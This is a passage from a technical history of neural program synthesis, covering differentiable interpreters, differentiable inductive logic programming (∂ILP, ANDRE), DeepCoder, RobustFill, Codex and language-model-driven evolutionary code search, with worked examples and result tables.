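The two groups' results also differ partly because they counted different things as solutions. The Neural Random-Access Machine's solutions to the linked-list and merging tasks worked only in soft form and failed after discretisation. Gaunt and colleagues were looking for source code, and by that standard the machine had not solved these tasks either.

### What the comparison left open

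The study tested one kind of gradient method, which uses an approximation that creates additional places where the search can get stuck. As Gaunt and colleagues say, it also measured only how efficiently each method searches for a program that fits a few correct examples. On that question the result is hard to dispute, because they gave gradient descent thousands of runs and the solvers one.

They also mention two attractions of gradient descent that the benchmarks do not measure. The loss can include extra terms, for example to favour short programs, though they concede that Z3 and Sketch can also be set up to optimise. A differentiable interpreter can also be part of a larger network that is trained as a whole. Feser and colleagues add that gradient descent can process a large dataset in small batches and may cope better with errors in the data. A solver that must satisfy every example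 finds no program if an error in one example makes that impossible.

Later work has often used gradients only for continuous quantities. *Compile Once, Differentiate Everywhere* (Sheneman, 2026) describes a differentiable interpreter for the programming language Scheme. A language model proposes the program's structure, and gradients adjust only its numerical constants. On a climate model of El Niño with up to 611 constants, this worked where search without gradients failed. Gradients still can't adjust a constant that affects only which branch the program takes. In the program "if x < α then βx, otherwise γx", they can adjust β and γ but not α. Macfarlane and colleagues do search for program structure by gradient descent, using combinations of learned symbols, but they still start from several points to avoid local minima.

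### Programs that call neural networks

Images are the clearest case of a problem that a constraint solver cannot handle directly. A follow-up paper, *Differentiable Programs with Neural Libraries* (Gaunt, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2016), extended TerpreT with functions that are small neural networks. Such a function takes an image and returns a distribution over whole numbers, which the interpreter uses like any other value. Training finds the program and the network weights together.

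Their first four tasks use a two-by-two grid of handwritten digits. Depending on the task, the program must add the two digits in the top row, left column, bottom row or right column. It can move a reading head around the grid, apply a network to the image under the head, and add two stored results. For the right column, it can move east, read a digit, move south, read the other digit, and add the two. The training data include the grid and the sum, but not the value of each digit. The program can still learn the digits from this data, because a sum of 0 means two zeros, a sum of 18 means two nines, and the sums in between narrow down the rest.

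In four more tasks, the grid contains handwritten arithmetic operators, which the program must apply to three given numbers. All eight tasks share a library of two networks, one that can learn digits and another that can learn operators. Gaunt and colleagues never add more than one untrained network at a time. If a program could choose freely between two untrained networks, the pair would train as a single large network, and later training could not separate their roles.

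The researchers presented the tasks roughly one after another, with only 1,000 different grids for each addition task. That was too few to learn any of these tasks alone, and training on just one gave an accuracy of around 40%. The table compares the system with the best of four purely neural alternatives on each task.

| Tasks | Programs with neural library | Best purely neural system |
|---|---|---|
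| Adding digits (four tasks) | 86–87% | 35–60% |
| Applying operators (four tasks) | 98–100% | 40–51% |

Both digits have to be right, so an accuracy of 87% is about what one would expect if the network recognised each digit 93% of the time. Accuracy on the first task kept rising after training on its examples had stopped, because the later tasks continued to improve the digit network. The strongest neural alternative for adding digits got worse at that task whenever training moved to operators. Gaunt and colleagues suspect that the programs protect the library, because a network receives no gradient from a program that does not call it, and so its weights do not change.

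The last task is to evaluate a handwritten expression of any length from left to right, so that 2 + 3 × 4 gives 20, which requires a loop. Starting from the trained library, the system was trained only on expressions with two digits. When it found the correct loop, the program was provably right for any number of digits, and the only remaining errors came from misread symbols. The digit network reached 97.5% accuracy, so it would read all the digits of a 16-digit expression correctly about two-thirds of the time. An LSTM trained on expressions of up to five digits was less accurate on long ones.

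But only two of 100 random starts found the loop. Both networks had already been trained, so nearly all the difficulty was in the discrete part of the problem. The language for this task allows only about a million programs, so a computer could test them one by one with the trained networks. Gaunt and colleagues say the main limitation of their design is that differentiable interpreters are difficult to train on anything much more complex.

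## Differentiable inductive logic programming, 2017 to 2026

The interpreters of Gaunt and colleagues run instructions in order, so one wrong instruction can spoil everything after it. In the simplest kind of logic program, order doesn't matter. The program is a set of if-then rules, and running it means drawing every conclusion that follows from the known facts. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *A Critical Review of Inductive Logic Programming Techniques for Explainable AI*, give a small family tree as an example:

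```
parent(i, a)
parent(a, b)
grandparent(X, Y) ← parent(X, Z), parent(Z, Y)
```

The first two lines are facts: i is a parent of a, and a is a parent of b. The words "parent" and "grandparent" are predicates, which stand for properties or relations, and i, a and b are constants, which here stand for people. The last line is a clause, or rule: if X is a parent of Z, and Z is a parent of Y, then X is a grandparent of Y. The part before the arrow is the head, the part after it is the body, and an expression like parent(X, Z) is an atom.

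Forward chaining is one way to run such a program. The computer finds all the constants that make a body true, adds the corresponding head to the facts, and repeats until no new facts appear. Here X = i, Z = a and Y = b give grandparent(i, b), and the next round adds nothing. The body of a clause may also use the predicate in its head, which allows chains of any length.

### Learning rules from examples

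An inductive logic programming system receives background facts, positive examples and negative examples, and looks for clauses that derive all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. The clauses are readable, and a few examples can be enough to learn them because a clause with variables applies to every constant.

Suppose the facts are succ(0, 1), succ(1, 2) and succ(2, 3), where succ(X, Y) means that Y comes directly after X. The task is to learn "less than" from the 16 pairs of numbers from 0 to 3, six of which are positive. This program solves it:

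```
less(X, Y) ← succ(X, Y)
less(X, Y) ← succ(X, Z), less(Z, Y)
```

Suppose less(0, 3) is mislabeled as a negative example. The correct program derives it, so a system that requires a perfect fit must reject that program. It may instead use succ(X, Z), succ(Z, Y) as the body of the second clause, so that a number counts as less than only the next two numbers. This program fits all 16 labels, including the wrong one, but fails on larger numbers. With more data, there may be no short program that fits every label when one is wrong. Zhang and colleagues list this brittleness among the main drawbacks of symbolic methods.

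### From candidate clauses to a loss

At DeepMind, Evans and Grefenstette (2017), in *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data*, replaced the strict requirement with a loss that gradient descent can reduce. Their system is called ∂ILP, where ∂ is the symbol for a derivative. It builds on an older method that generates a large set of clauses, gives each an on-off switch, and has a constraint solver set the switches. ∂ILP uses soft selection in place of the switches:

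1. A person supplies two templates for each predicate to be learned. A template states how many variables a clause may have besides those in its head, and whether its body uses predicates that are themselves being learned.
2. The system generates every clause that fits a template and has exactly two atoms in its body. It discards duplicates, clauses with a head variable missing from the body, and clauses that repeat the head in the body.
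3. Each pair of clauses, one from each template, receives a score. A softmax turns the scores for a predicate into weights.
4. Every possible fact has a truth value between 0 and 1. At the start, background facts have the value 1 and all others 0.
5. At each inference step, the system applies all the clauses. The value of a body is the product of its two atoms' values. If several choices of Z work, the largest product counts, and for a pair of clauses the larger result counts. The system averages the results of all pairs using their weights, then combines the average y with the fact's old value x as x + y − xy.
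6. After a fixed number of steps, the loss is the average cross-entropy, which is −log v for a positive example with value v and −log(1 − v) for a negative one.

Training adjusts only the scores of the clause pairs.

### "Less than" in three steps

Evans and Grefenstette work through the "less than" example with letters in place of numbers. Their first template allows no extra variable and only background predicates, so the possible atoms are succ(X, X), succ(X, Y), succ(Y, X) and succ(Y, Y). These form ten combinations of two, counting repeats. Two of the combinations omit one of the head variables, which leaves eight clauses. The second template allows one extra variable, Z, and requires "less" in the body, which gives 58 clauses. Choosing one clause from each template gives 8 × 58 = 464 possible pairs.

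Suppose the correct pair has a weight of 0.9, and the remaining 0.1 is spread over pairs that never apply, such as those that require a number to come directly after itself. The truth values then develop as follows:

| Fact | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| less(0, 1) | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| less(0, 2) | 0 | 0.81 | 0.979 |
| less(0, 3) | 0 | 0 | 0.729 |

In step 2, succ(0, 1) has the value 1 and less(1, 2) has the value 0.9, so the correct pair gives less(0, 2) a value of 0.9. Multiplying this by the pair's weight of 0.9 gives 0.81. The longest chain depends most on the weight, and less(0, 3) alone accounts for about seven-eighths of the loss. Moving more weight to the correct pair reduces the loss.

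To print the program, Evans and Grefenstette take every clause whose weight exceeds 0.1, a threshold they call arbitrary. When the data had no errors, the weights settled completely on one choice unless training got stuck, so there was practically no discretisation gap.

For the numbers from 0 to 9, ∂ILP found one program whose second clause had the body less(X, Z), less(Z, Y). This clause combines two known less-than facts, so the largest gap between X and Y that the program can cover doubles with each step. It needs only five steps, while the version above needs nine. Once printed, either program can run until it derives no new facts, so the fixed number of steps no longer limits it.

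### How the memory grows

The counts of eight and 58 apply to a single background predicate. With e background predicates, each relating two things, the same counting gives 7e² + e clauses for the first template and 41e + 17 for the second.

| Background predicates | First template | Second template | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 58 | 464 |
| 2 | 30 | 99 | 2,970 |
| 10 | 710 | 427 | 303,170 |

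The number of pairs thus grows roughly with the cube of the number of predicates. For each pair, the system must also store results for every possible fact. With P predicates and C constants, there are at most

n = P · C² + 1

facts, where the 1 is a dummy fact that is always false. By Evans and Grefenstette's formulas, T steps of inference require about 2nT + 3nC stored numbers per pair. The last term contains C³, so ten times as many constants need about a thousand times as much memory.

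The small "less than" task needs memory for about 276,000 numbers, or roughly one megabyte. With 100 constants instead of four, it would need about 11 gigabytes, even if three steps were still enough. With ten background predicates as well, it would need about 41 terabytes.

Evans and Grefenstette therefore limited predicates to at most two places and tested only tasks with small training sets. Over 100 constants, a three-place predicate would add a million possible facts, compared with 10,000 for a two-place predicate. The limits excluded a chess problem and a robot waiter problem that Metagol, a symbolic learner, could handle.

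Evans and Grefenstette first tried scoring the clauses of each template separately, which needs only 8 + 58 = 66 weights instead of 464. On the harder tasks, training got stuck in local optima. They blame the information lost when the design merged a predicate's two clauses by taking the larger value for each fact.

### How often training succeeded

They tested ∂ILP on 20 tasks involving numbers, lists, family trees and graphs, with 200 random starts for each. A run succeeded if its error on new data was almost zero. On 11 tasks every run succeeded, and on four more at least 92% did. These are the other five:

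| Task | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Uncle | 70% |
| Graph node next to a red one | 50.5% |
| Even numbers, by inventing "plus two" | 48.5% |
| Divisible by 5 ("Buzz") | 14% |
| Divisible by 3 ("Fizz") | 10% |

Elsewhere in the same work, Evans and Grefenstette report a 30% success rate for Buzz. A low rate matters less than in many earlier systems, because they can pick the run with the lowest training loss from many runs. The clauses contain no constants, so the system can't memorise individual examples, and they describe it as "doomed to generalise". At a success rate of 10%, the chance that 100 runs all fail is about one in 38,000.

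For Fizz, the system trained only on the numbers from 0 to 6. It invented two helper predicates, "plus two" and "plus three", and produced a program that works for numbers of any size. For Buzz, the researchers supplied both helpers as background facts, so the system only had to combine them into "plus five".

Metagol solved 17 of the 20 tasks. On the other three, it looped forever when a recursive rule met a cycle in the data. Evans and Grefenstette warn against a direct comparison because the two systems need different kinds of templates. Metagol's templates specify where each variable goes, while ∂ILP's specify only the number of extra variables. Even so, Evans and Grefenstette regard the need for templates as the main weakness of their own system. They also had a cluster of computers try templates one after another, which avoided the manual work but took a huge amount of computation.

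The choice of formula for "and" also affected training. Multiplying the two atoms' values passes some gradient to both atoms, while taking the smaller value passes it to only one. Using the smaller value instead of the product lowered the success rate from 100% to 44% on one version of the even-number task, but raised it from 14% to 35% on Buzz.

### Wrong labels

In another experiment, Evans and Grefenstette labeled a share of the positive examples as negative and vice versa, and kept these wrong labels fixed throughout training. They report the mean squared error on test data, which would be 0.25 for a system that always answers 0.5.

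| Task | 10% wrong labels | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predecessor | 0.000 | 0.117 | 0.425 |
| Less than | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.071 |
| Member of a list | 0.000 | 0.013 | 0.034 |
| Son | 0.065 | 0.171 | 0.400 |
| Connected nodes | 0.005 | 0.079 | 0.250 |
| Undirected edge | 0.000 | 0.007 | 0.032 |

With 10% of labels wrong, the error was zero on four tasks and close to zero on a fifth. This is an improvement over strict learners, which can fail because of a single wrong label. But these are the soft model's errors, and the printed clauses could do better or worse. The cross-entropy penalty for a confident answer that contradicts a label has no upper limit, so wrong labels can keep some weight on clauses that don't belong in the program.

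The tolerance comes from allowing errors, which doesn't require gradients. On five of the six tasks, the system had to learn only one predicate, so an ordinary program could run each clause pair with true-or-false logic and keep the one with the fewest errors. ∂ILP already computes every pair's results at every step of training.

The soft method gains an advantage when it must learn several predicates together. Adding one invented two-place predicate to the "less than" example, with the same templates, gives 1,400 possible pairs of clauses for each of the two predicates. An exhaustive search would have to test 1,400² combinations, or nearly two million, while ∂ILP stores 2,800 weights. Only one of the noise tests, the "son" task, involved learning several predicates together, and it had the largest error at both 10% and 20% noise.

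### Rules about images

A strict symbolic learner also requires each fact to be either true or false. To test ∂ILP on uncertain facts, Evans and Grefenstette connected it to an image network they had already trained to recognise handwritten digits with 98% accuracy. If the network assigns an 80% probability to an image showing a 2, the fact image(2) starts with the value 0.8.

In one task, the system saw two images and a label stating whether the left digit was smaller. One of its solutions was:

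```
target ← image2(X), pred1(X)
pred1(X) ← image1(Y), pred2(Y, X)
pred2(X, Y) ← succ(X, Y)
pred2(X, Y) ← pred2(Z, Y), pred2(X, Z)
```

The invented predicate pred2 is "less than". The researchers then withheld some combinations of digits, for example every pair of images showing a 2 and a 4. An ordinary network got worse as they withheld more. ∂ILP still performed well with 70% missing, although it never succeeded from every random start.

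Gaunt and colleagues had trained their digit network together with the program, using only the results of sums. Evans and Grefenstette instead froze most of their image network. When they let training decide which image stands for which number, the system sometimes matched images to different numbers from the ones they showed. In one run it learned the predecessor relation by treating an image of n as the number 9 − n. "Successor" in the printed rule then meant "predecessor" in the images, so a reader who saw only the rule would misunderstand it.

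### Successors and their rules

Later systems tried to depend less on templates, and some did not keep readable rules. Neural logic machines, introduced in 2019, replace logical operations with small neural networks, so the procedure is in the networks' weights, as in a neural Turing machine. Sharifi, Wei and Fallah (2026), in *ANDRE*, count them among the methods that sacrifice interpretability this way.

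Also in 2019, Payani and Fekri introduced dNL-ILP, which gives each candidate atom a weight for belonging to a rule. Users can read the rules from the large weights, and the system does not need a separate weight for each pair of clauses. αILP, a 2023 system for images of scenes, first finds explicit rules by beam search, which extends only the most promising candidates at each stage. It then weights these rules by gradient descent, so they remain readable.

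Sharifi and colleagues published ANDRE in May 2026. For each candidate atom in each rule, a softmax assigns probabilities to three options: include the atom, include its negation, or leave it out. An atom left out counts as 1, which does not affect an "and". With five candidate atoms, one rule has 3⁵ = 243 possible forms but only 15 weights. Extra terms in the loss push each choice towards a single option, make the rules differ, and ensure that every head variable appears in the body. After training, the system keeps the most probable option for each atom, or leaves the atom out if the weights are still too evenly spread.

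ANDRE needs no templates, but people still list the candidate atoms for each task. For "predecessor", the list contains only successor(X₂, X₁), which is already the answer. The network applies its rules once instead of chaining forward. If a rule's body contains the predicate being learned, that predicate's truth value has to come from the training data.

This design needs less memory but more training data. ANDRE is trained on a table of cases, each containing the truth values of all the candidate atoms for one assignment of the variables. For one dataset about countries, 1,110 facts became about 1.8 million training cases. ANDRE can process the cases in batches, so it can work with a dataset of 1,209 constants, far more than ∂ILP can handle.

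### Operators and noise in ANDRE

For "and", ANDRE uses a smooth version of the minimum:

C = Σ Bⱼ · exp(−βBⱼ) / Σ exp(−βBₖ),

where the Bⱼ are the values of the atoms in a rule and β is 20. Smaller values receive more weight. For 0.6 and 0.7, the result is about 0.61, while the product is 0.42. With ten atoms at 0.9, the product falls to 0.35 and the smooth minimum stays at 0.9. Sharifi and colleagues argue that this makes the system better suited to uncertain facts, and replacing it and the matching "or" with products reduced average test accuracy from 92% to 76%.

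ANDRE's test data favour its use of a smooth minimum over a product. Its developers drew a value between 0 and 1 for each atom and labelled a case as true if every atom in a rule was on the correct side of 0.5. This is equivalent to requiring the minimum to exceed 0.5, and ANDRE compares its smooth minimum with 0.5. Values of 0.6 and 0.7 make a case true under this labelling, although their product is 0.42. If the values were independent probabilities, the product would be the correct probability that both atoms are true.

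In the noise tests, Sharifi and colleagues flipped between 5% and 45% of the labels and checked whether the system recovered the original rules:

| Rules to recover | Training cases | Recovered with | Not recovered with |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, with two atoms | 200 | 10%, 20%, 25% flipped | 30% flipped |
| Two, with two atoms each | 500 | 5%, 15%, 25% | 35%, 45% |
| Three, one with three atoms | 1,000 | 5%, 10%, 15% | 20%, 25% |

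This makes nine successes in 14 settings, compared with one for DFORL, a differentiable rule learner from 2024. These results concern the extracted rules themselves, unlike the errors reported for ∂ILP under noise.

ANDRE and DFORL both had perfect accuracy on ten classical tasks without noise. In the same comparison, ∂ILP scored zero on even numbers, which conflicts with Evans and Grefenstette's own results, where every run succeeded on one version of that task.

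### Readable rules can still be wrong

On larger datasets, some of ANDRE's rules make little sense. Under one rule for a university dataset, X₁ is advised by X₂ if X₁ has a course level that is also X₂'s position, which, taken literally, could hardly ever apply. For data on Alzheimer's drugs, eight of the ten listed rules have the same accuracy, 76.89% in training and 76.09% in testing. This would happen if none of them ever applied and the answer was always "false".

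Under one rule for countries, X₁ is inside X₂ whenever both border the same third place. The rule is more than 99% accurate, but almost any rule that rarely applies can score that well if nearly all the test pairs are false, so accuracy alone is a poor guide to whether the rule is right.

Even the printed rule for "less than" has its arguments reversed. It derives less(X₃, X₁) from successor(X₁, X₃), so the fact successor(0, 1) makes 1 less than 0. This may be only a slip in notation, because the system classified the test data correctly. Because the rules are explicit, people can notice such problems, but they have to read the rules to do so.

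### Comparison with symbolic learners

Symbolic learners improved as well. Popper, introduced by Cropper and Morel in 2021, generates a program, tests it on the examples, and learns from its failures. After a single failed test, it can eliminate many other candidates without running them. If the program derives a negative example, it is too general, so Popper also rules out every more general program. If the program misses a positive example, it is too specific, so Popper rules out more specific ones.

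In this strict form, Popper is vulnerable to wrong labels. In the "less than" example, wrongly labelling less(0, 3) as negative would eliminate the correct program and every more general one. Sharifi and colleagues criticise Popper for its sensitivity to noise, but they cite Evans and Grefenstette, whose experiments predate Popper. They also leave Popper out of their own comparisons, so their results can't show whether gradient descent does better than modern symbolic search on noisy data.

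Robustness to wrong labels is a weak argument for gradients on its own, because symbolic learners can also be designed to tolerate errors. Later versions of Popper no longer require a perfect fit and instead weigh the number of misclassified examples against the length of the program. Evans and Grefenstette describe an earlier system for learning clauses from noisy data, nFOIL (2005), which combined clause search with a simple probability model and did well on a standard chemistry dataset. Unlike ∂ILP, nFOIL could not learn recursive clauses.

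Uncertain inputs are a better argument for differentiable learners. A purely symbolic learner must first turn an image network's probabilities into definite facts, and each wrong decision adds an error to its data. A differentiable learner can use the probabilities directly and, in principle, train the image network too, though Evans and Grefenstette left fully joint training to future work.

### Why work on logic continued

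Logic programs avoid some of the problems that made differentiable interpreters hard to train. Bošnjak and colleagues found that an uncertain choice could blur the program counter and disturb every later step. Forward chaining has no program counter, and it never overwrites a fact with something unrelated. A wrong clause with a small weight adds false conclusions with low values, but the correct clauses still work. Many benchmark programs also need only a few inference steps, so gradients have a short path to travel.

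The rules are also useful in themselves. Anyone who needs a sorting program can write one, but nobody may know in advance which rules describe a database of medical terms or a set of chemical compounds. Sharifi and colleagues mention autonomous driving and aviation as fields where people want to inspect what a system has learned. In such cases, even a few short rules that have some exceptions can be valuable.

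However, the programs have remained small. Sharifi and colleagues acknowledge that ANDRE is designed for fairly shallow rules and may struggle with deeply nested ones. Its published rules also contain no invented predicates, which ∂ILP used to define "divisible by 3" in terms of "successor".

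## Why research moved to guided search and large language models, 2016 to 2026

Some researchers kept working on rule learning, but most of those who had used gradient descent to find step-by-step programs soon turned to other methods. Alexander Gaunt, Marc Brockschmidt and Daniel Tarlow worked on the solver comparison of August 2016, and by November they had helped build DeepCoder, which searches for programs by conventional methods and uses a neural network only to guide the search. The reason given in *DeepCoder* (Balog, Gaunt and colleagues, 2016) is that the comparison had shown differentiable interpreters to be inferior to discrete search.

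Gaunt and colleagues had already suggested treating program synthesis as recognising patterns in large amounts of data, and letting people describe the program in other ways as well as through examples, for instance in English. They saw little to gain from better ways of searching for a program that fits a handful of examples. They didn't want to discourage work on machine learning for programs, and some of them went on to build the neural libraries that learned to read digits.

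Rishabh Singh and Pushmeet Kohli, who also worked on the comparison, joined projects in which a network writes a program as text. Łukasz Kaiser, Ilya Sutskever and Wojciech Zaremba had developed or tested the Neural GPU, and in 2021 all three co-authored the paper that presented Codex, a language model that writes code. The author lists show that these researchers changed methods, but not why they did.

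In 2018, Kant described this line of work as a tradeoff between expressiveness and trainability. Given enough memory and time, a neural Turing machine or a differentiable neural computer can in principle perform any computation, but Kant judged both to be much harder to train than simpler networks. Fixed operations made it possible to learn longer programs, and execution traces made training even more reliable. Kant regarded the differentiable interpreter as a proof of concept that was very far from competing with traditional methods, and saw the most promise in combining neural networks with symbolic search.

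Most of these researchers kept gradient descent for training networks. They stopped sending gradients through a running program.

### A network that guides the search

A differentiable interpreter starts from scratch on every problem, so solving a thousand problems doesn't help it solve the next one. Balog and colleagues wanted to train a network on many problems so that it would learn which examples tend to go with which programs.

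Programs in DeepCoder's language are short sequences of function calls on whole numbers and lists. One of them reads:

```
a ← the input list
b ← FILTER (<0) a
c ← MAP (*4) b
d ← SORT c
e ← REVERSE d
```

For the input −17, −3, 4, 11, 0, −5, −9, 13, 6, 6, −8, 11, this program keeps the negative numbers, multiplies them by 4 and sorts them in descending order. The result is −12, −20, −32, −36, −68. It contains clues to the program, since its numbers are all negative, divisible by 4 and in descending order.

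To teach a network to use such clues, the researchers had a computer generate programs, suitable inputs and the matching outputs. This can produce millions of training problems without anyone collecting data. The network takes five examples of a program's behaviour, processes each one separately and averages the results. It then outputs the probability that each of the language's 34 functions and settings, such as SORT or (*4), occurs somewhere in the program.

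A conventional search then takes over. In the scheme that benefited most, it first tries only programs made from the most probable functions. If none fits the examples, it adds the next most probable function and starts again. Balog and colleagues roughly model the search time as proportional to Cᵀ, where C is the number of available functions and T is the length of the program. For programs with five calls, searching with 10 functions instead of 34 would then be about 450 (3.4⁵) times faster.

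If the network gives a low probability to a function that the program needs, the search takes longer but can still succeed. In a differentiable interpreter, a low weight on the right operation also weakens the gradient that could increase that weight.

The researchers tested four search methods on 500 programs, each with three function calls. The language allows about two million programs of that length. The table shows the time limit per problem needed to solve 40% of the 500. Without the network, each search used how often each function occurred overall.

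| Search method | Without the network | With the network | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth-first search | 126 ms | 33 ms | 3.9 times |
| Adding functions step by step | 335 ms | 6.1 ms | 54.6 times |
| λ² | 49.6 s | 0.52 s | 94.6 times |
| Sketch | over 1,000 s | 455 s | over 2.2 times |

The gains varied a good deal. To solve 60% of the problems, λ² needed a time limit of 13.5 seconds with the network and 84.2 seconds without it, only a sixfold improvement. Plain search was already fast for programs of this size, since the second method solved 60% of the problems in under a second each without the network. Balog and colleagues therefore also tried programs with five calls, of which there are about ten billion, using a network trained on programs with four. The predictions still made the search much faster.

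They had also trained a network to write the entire program by itself. It needed a time limit of 292 seconds to solve 20% of the three-call problems, and it matched the other methods only on programs with one or two calls.

DeepCoder could solve some of the simplest problems on programming competition websites. In one, the program finds the total price of the k cheapest paintings in a shop by sorting the prices and adding up the first k. DeepCoder's language has no explicit loops, and Balog and colleagues caution that their examples, which use numbers up to 256 in size, are probably more informative than typical examples.

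### A network that writes the program

In *Neuro-Symbolic Program Synthesis*, Parisotto, Mohamed and colleagues (2016) identified three problems with networks that learn programs: they take a lot of computation and are hard to train, each program needs its own training, and the result is hard to interpret or verify. They acknowledge that differentiable interpreters produce readable programs, but these still need separate training for each task. Their network reads a set of examples and builds a program for them piece by piece. It solved 38% of 238 real spreadsheet tasks of the kind that Excel's FlashFill handles.

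Devlin, Uesato and colleagues (2017), in *RobustFill*, did much better with a simpler network that writes the program from beginning to end, one token at a time. A token here is a function name or a setting. Given the examples January → jan, February → feb and March → mar, the system should write

```
ToCase(Lower, SubStr(1,3))
```

which takes the first three characters and makes them lower case.

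A separate copy of the network reads each example, and all copies share the same weights. At every step, the system takes the largest value of each component across the copies and turns the result into one distribution over 430 tokens. Devlin and colleagues trained it on 256 million randomly generated programs with four examples each, which took about 24 hours on two graphics processors.

For a new task, the system keeps up to 1,000 promising partial programs and extends them in parallel. An ordinary interpreter then runs the finished candidates on the examples, and the system returns the most probable one that reproduces them all. The best version also runs unfinished programs and drops any whose output so far doesn't match the beginning of the required text.

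The test consisted of 205 tasks from real spreadsheets. The system saw four examples per task, and a task counted as solved only if the program was also right on six other examples.

| System | Candidates kept | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Parisotto and colleagues | 1,000 | 34% |
| RobustFill | 100 | 89% |
| RobustFill | 1,000 | 92% |
| FlashFill in Excel | – | 92% |

Neither comparison is entirely fair. FlashFill's developers had built it by hand using these same tasks. And about a fifth of the tasks require a function that RobustFill's language has and the language of Parisotto and colleagues lacks, so some of the improvement from 34% to 92% comes from the difference in language.

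RobustFill's main advantage over FlashFill was its tolerance of typing errors. When the researchers added random errors to the four examples, RobustFill still solved 80% of the tasks and FlashFill only 6%. To prepare for such errors, they had trained RobustFill on examples containing them and designed it to select the program whose outputs differed from the examples in the fewest characters. Feser and colleagues had hoped that differentiable interpreters would cope better with faulty data. RobustFill showed that a system that writes discrete programs can also tolerate such data.

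Devlin and colleagues also trained a nearly identical network to produce the missing outputs directly, without writing a program. It solved 53% of the tasks, compared with 81% for a matching version that wrote programs and kept 100 candidates. When the program-writing network kept only one candidate, the two did about equally well. The advantage therefore came from running the candidate programs on the known examples and rejecting those that failed. An output string for a new input can't be checked this way. The direct network got some but not all of the six hidden examples right in 33% of the tasks, compared with less than 10% for the program-writing network.

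### Language models trained on code

DeepCoder and RobustFill each needed a small programming language designed for one kind of task. Kant suggested in 2018 that systems should also learn to program from English instructions, and that the descriptions in existing code would make good training data. Kant thought successful systems might one day write, translate and debug code without human effort, but that this would probably take several decades.

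Three years later, Chen, Tworek and colleagues presented Codex in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). They started with GPT-3, a family of transformers that OpenAI had trained to predict the next token in large amounts of text, and trained it further on 159 gigabytes of Python code from public GitHub repositories. At every position, the existing code supplies the correct next token, much as an execution trace supplies the correct next step. Training doesn't run the programs, so the gradient no longer depends on how long they run.

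To test the model, Chen and colleagues wrote 164 problems by hand, because GitHub already contains solutions to many published ones. Each problem has the first line of a Python function, a description in English and, on average, 7.7 tests. The largest Codex model, with 12 billion weights, passed all the tests for 28.8% of the problems on the first attempt. GPT-3 solved none, and GPT-J, a general language model whose training data included some code, solved 11.4%.

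With 100 attempts per problem, Codex solved 70.2%. Chen and colleagues estimated such figures by generating n = 200 programs per problem, counting the number c of correct ones, and computing the chance that a random selection of k contains at least one of them:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If one program out of five is correct, for example, the chance for k = 2 is 1 − 6/10 = 0.4.

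Making many attempts helps most on hard problems. One test problem asks for the inverse of a function that rotates groups of three letters. A single attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, while a hundred attempts have a 39% chance of including a correct program. Codex, like RobustFill, then depends on running the programs to identify a correct one. A version of Codex with extra training on correct functions solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt and 77.5% when the tests picked the best of 100. It solved 44.5% when the researchers instead picked the program to which the model gave the highest average probability.

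Codex had trouble with descriptions of long chains of operations and with applying the right operation to the right variable. A program executor can reliably run a long chain and apply each operation to its variable, but only if Codex has specified them correctly in the code.

These results show how the change began, but they are weak evidence of what language models can do now. In 2026, researchers routinely use these models to improve programs over many rounds.

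### Evolving programs

Genetic programming, which John Koza described in a 1992 book, applies random changes to a population of programs and keeps the best. FunSearch (2023) and AlphaEvolve (2025), two systems from Google DeepMind, use a language model to propose the changes. Balog, who had worked on DeepCoder, and Kohli, who had worked on RobustFill, helped develop FunSearch.

*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the procedure:

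1. A person supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator, which is a program that gives each candidate a score.
2. The system takes programs from its database and puts them into a prompt.
3. A language model suggests changes to the code.
4. The system compiles and scores the new programs, and the best correct ones go into the database for later rounds.

AlphaEvolve doesn't change the language model's weights while searching for a program, so the search doesn't use gradient descent. The evaluator doesn't have to be differentiable, because the system only needs a score from it.

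For mathematical problems, the evolving program is often itself a search procedure. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), this makes good use of a language model that needs a lot of compute, because the search procedure can then run many times with little compute. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) reports new results on how many 1s a table of 0s and 1s can hold without containing certain forbidden patterns. *AgenticEvolve* (October 2026) uses language-model agents to design and run experiments during the search.

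The best score in a run doesn't show how the system reached it. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) therefore recorded 121 runs of 100 rounds each on 16 tasks, six from mathematics and ten from a programming contest. They used a language model to classify every change to the code, and its labels exactly matched a person's for 74.5% of a sample of 200 changes.

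The search most often adjusted a number in the program, although changes to the program's structure or efficiency improved the score more often. About 30% of the lines added during the search were exact copies of lines deleted earlier. The final program was typically four to six changes away from the starting program, so most rounds contributed nothing to it.

High scores could also be misleading. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored the best programs from the contest tasks on the organisers' private tests. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems, meaning their public scores improved but their private ones did not. On one problem, one system gained 1,606 rating points in the private tests and another lost 1,610, although both had improved their public scores. Like gradient descent, this kind of search optimises the score it is given, so it can produce a program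 that fits the available tests but is still wrong.

### Reasons the researchers gave

The best-documented reason for the change is that gradient descent performs poorly as a search method. Balog and colleagues cite this reason directly, and the solver comparison supports it. *Understanding in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a review, repeats the judgement and gives λ² as an example of a better method. But this reason applies mainly to finding exact source code from a few examples. On real questions about tables, the Neural Programmer did about as well as the best search-based system, and it needed soft choices to do so. Poor search also can't be the whole reason for giving up the neural Turing machine, which learned to copy and sort and did not produce source code.

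All three early papers discuss the need for new training on each task. Balog and colleagues, Parisotto and colleagues, and Devlin and colleagues each present a network that handles new tasks without further training. RobustFill's 24 hours of training average about seven minutes per task over the 205 test tasks, and would average less than a tenth of a second over a million tasks. Solving a task with 100 candidates takes about 0.3 seconds.

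This objection applied to most differentiable interpreters but not to every earlier system. The Neural Programmer, the Neural Programmer-Interpreter and the neural libraries of Gaunt and colleagues all reused what they had learned for more than one task, so separate training was a common weakness but not a necessary one.

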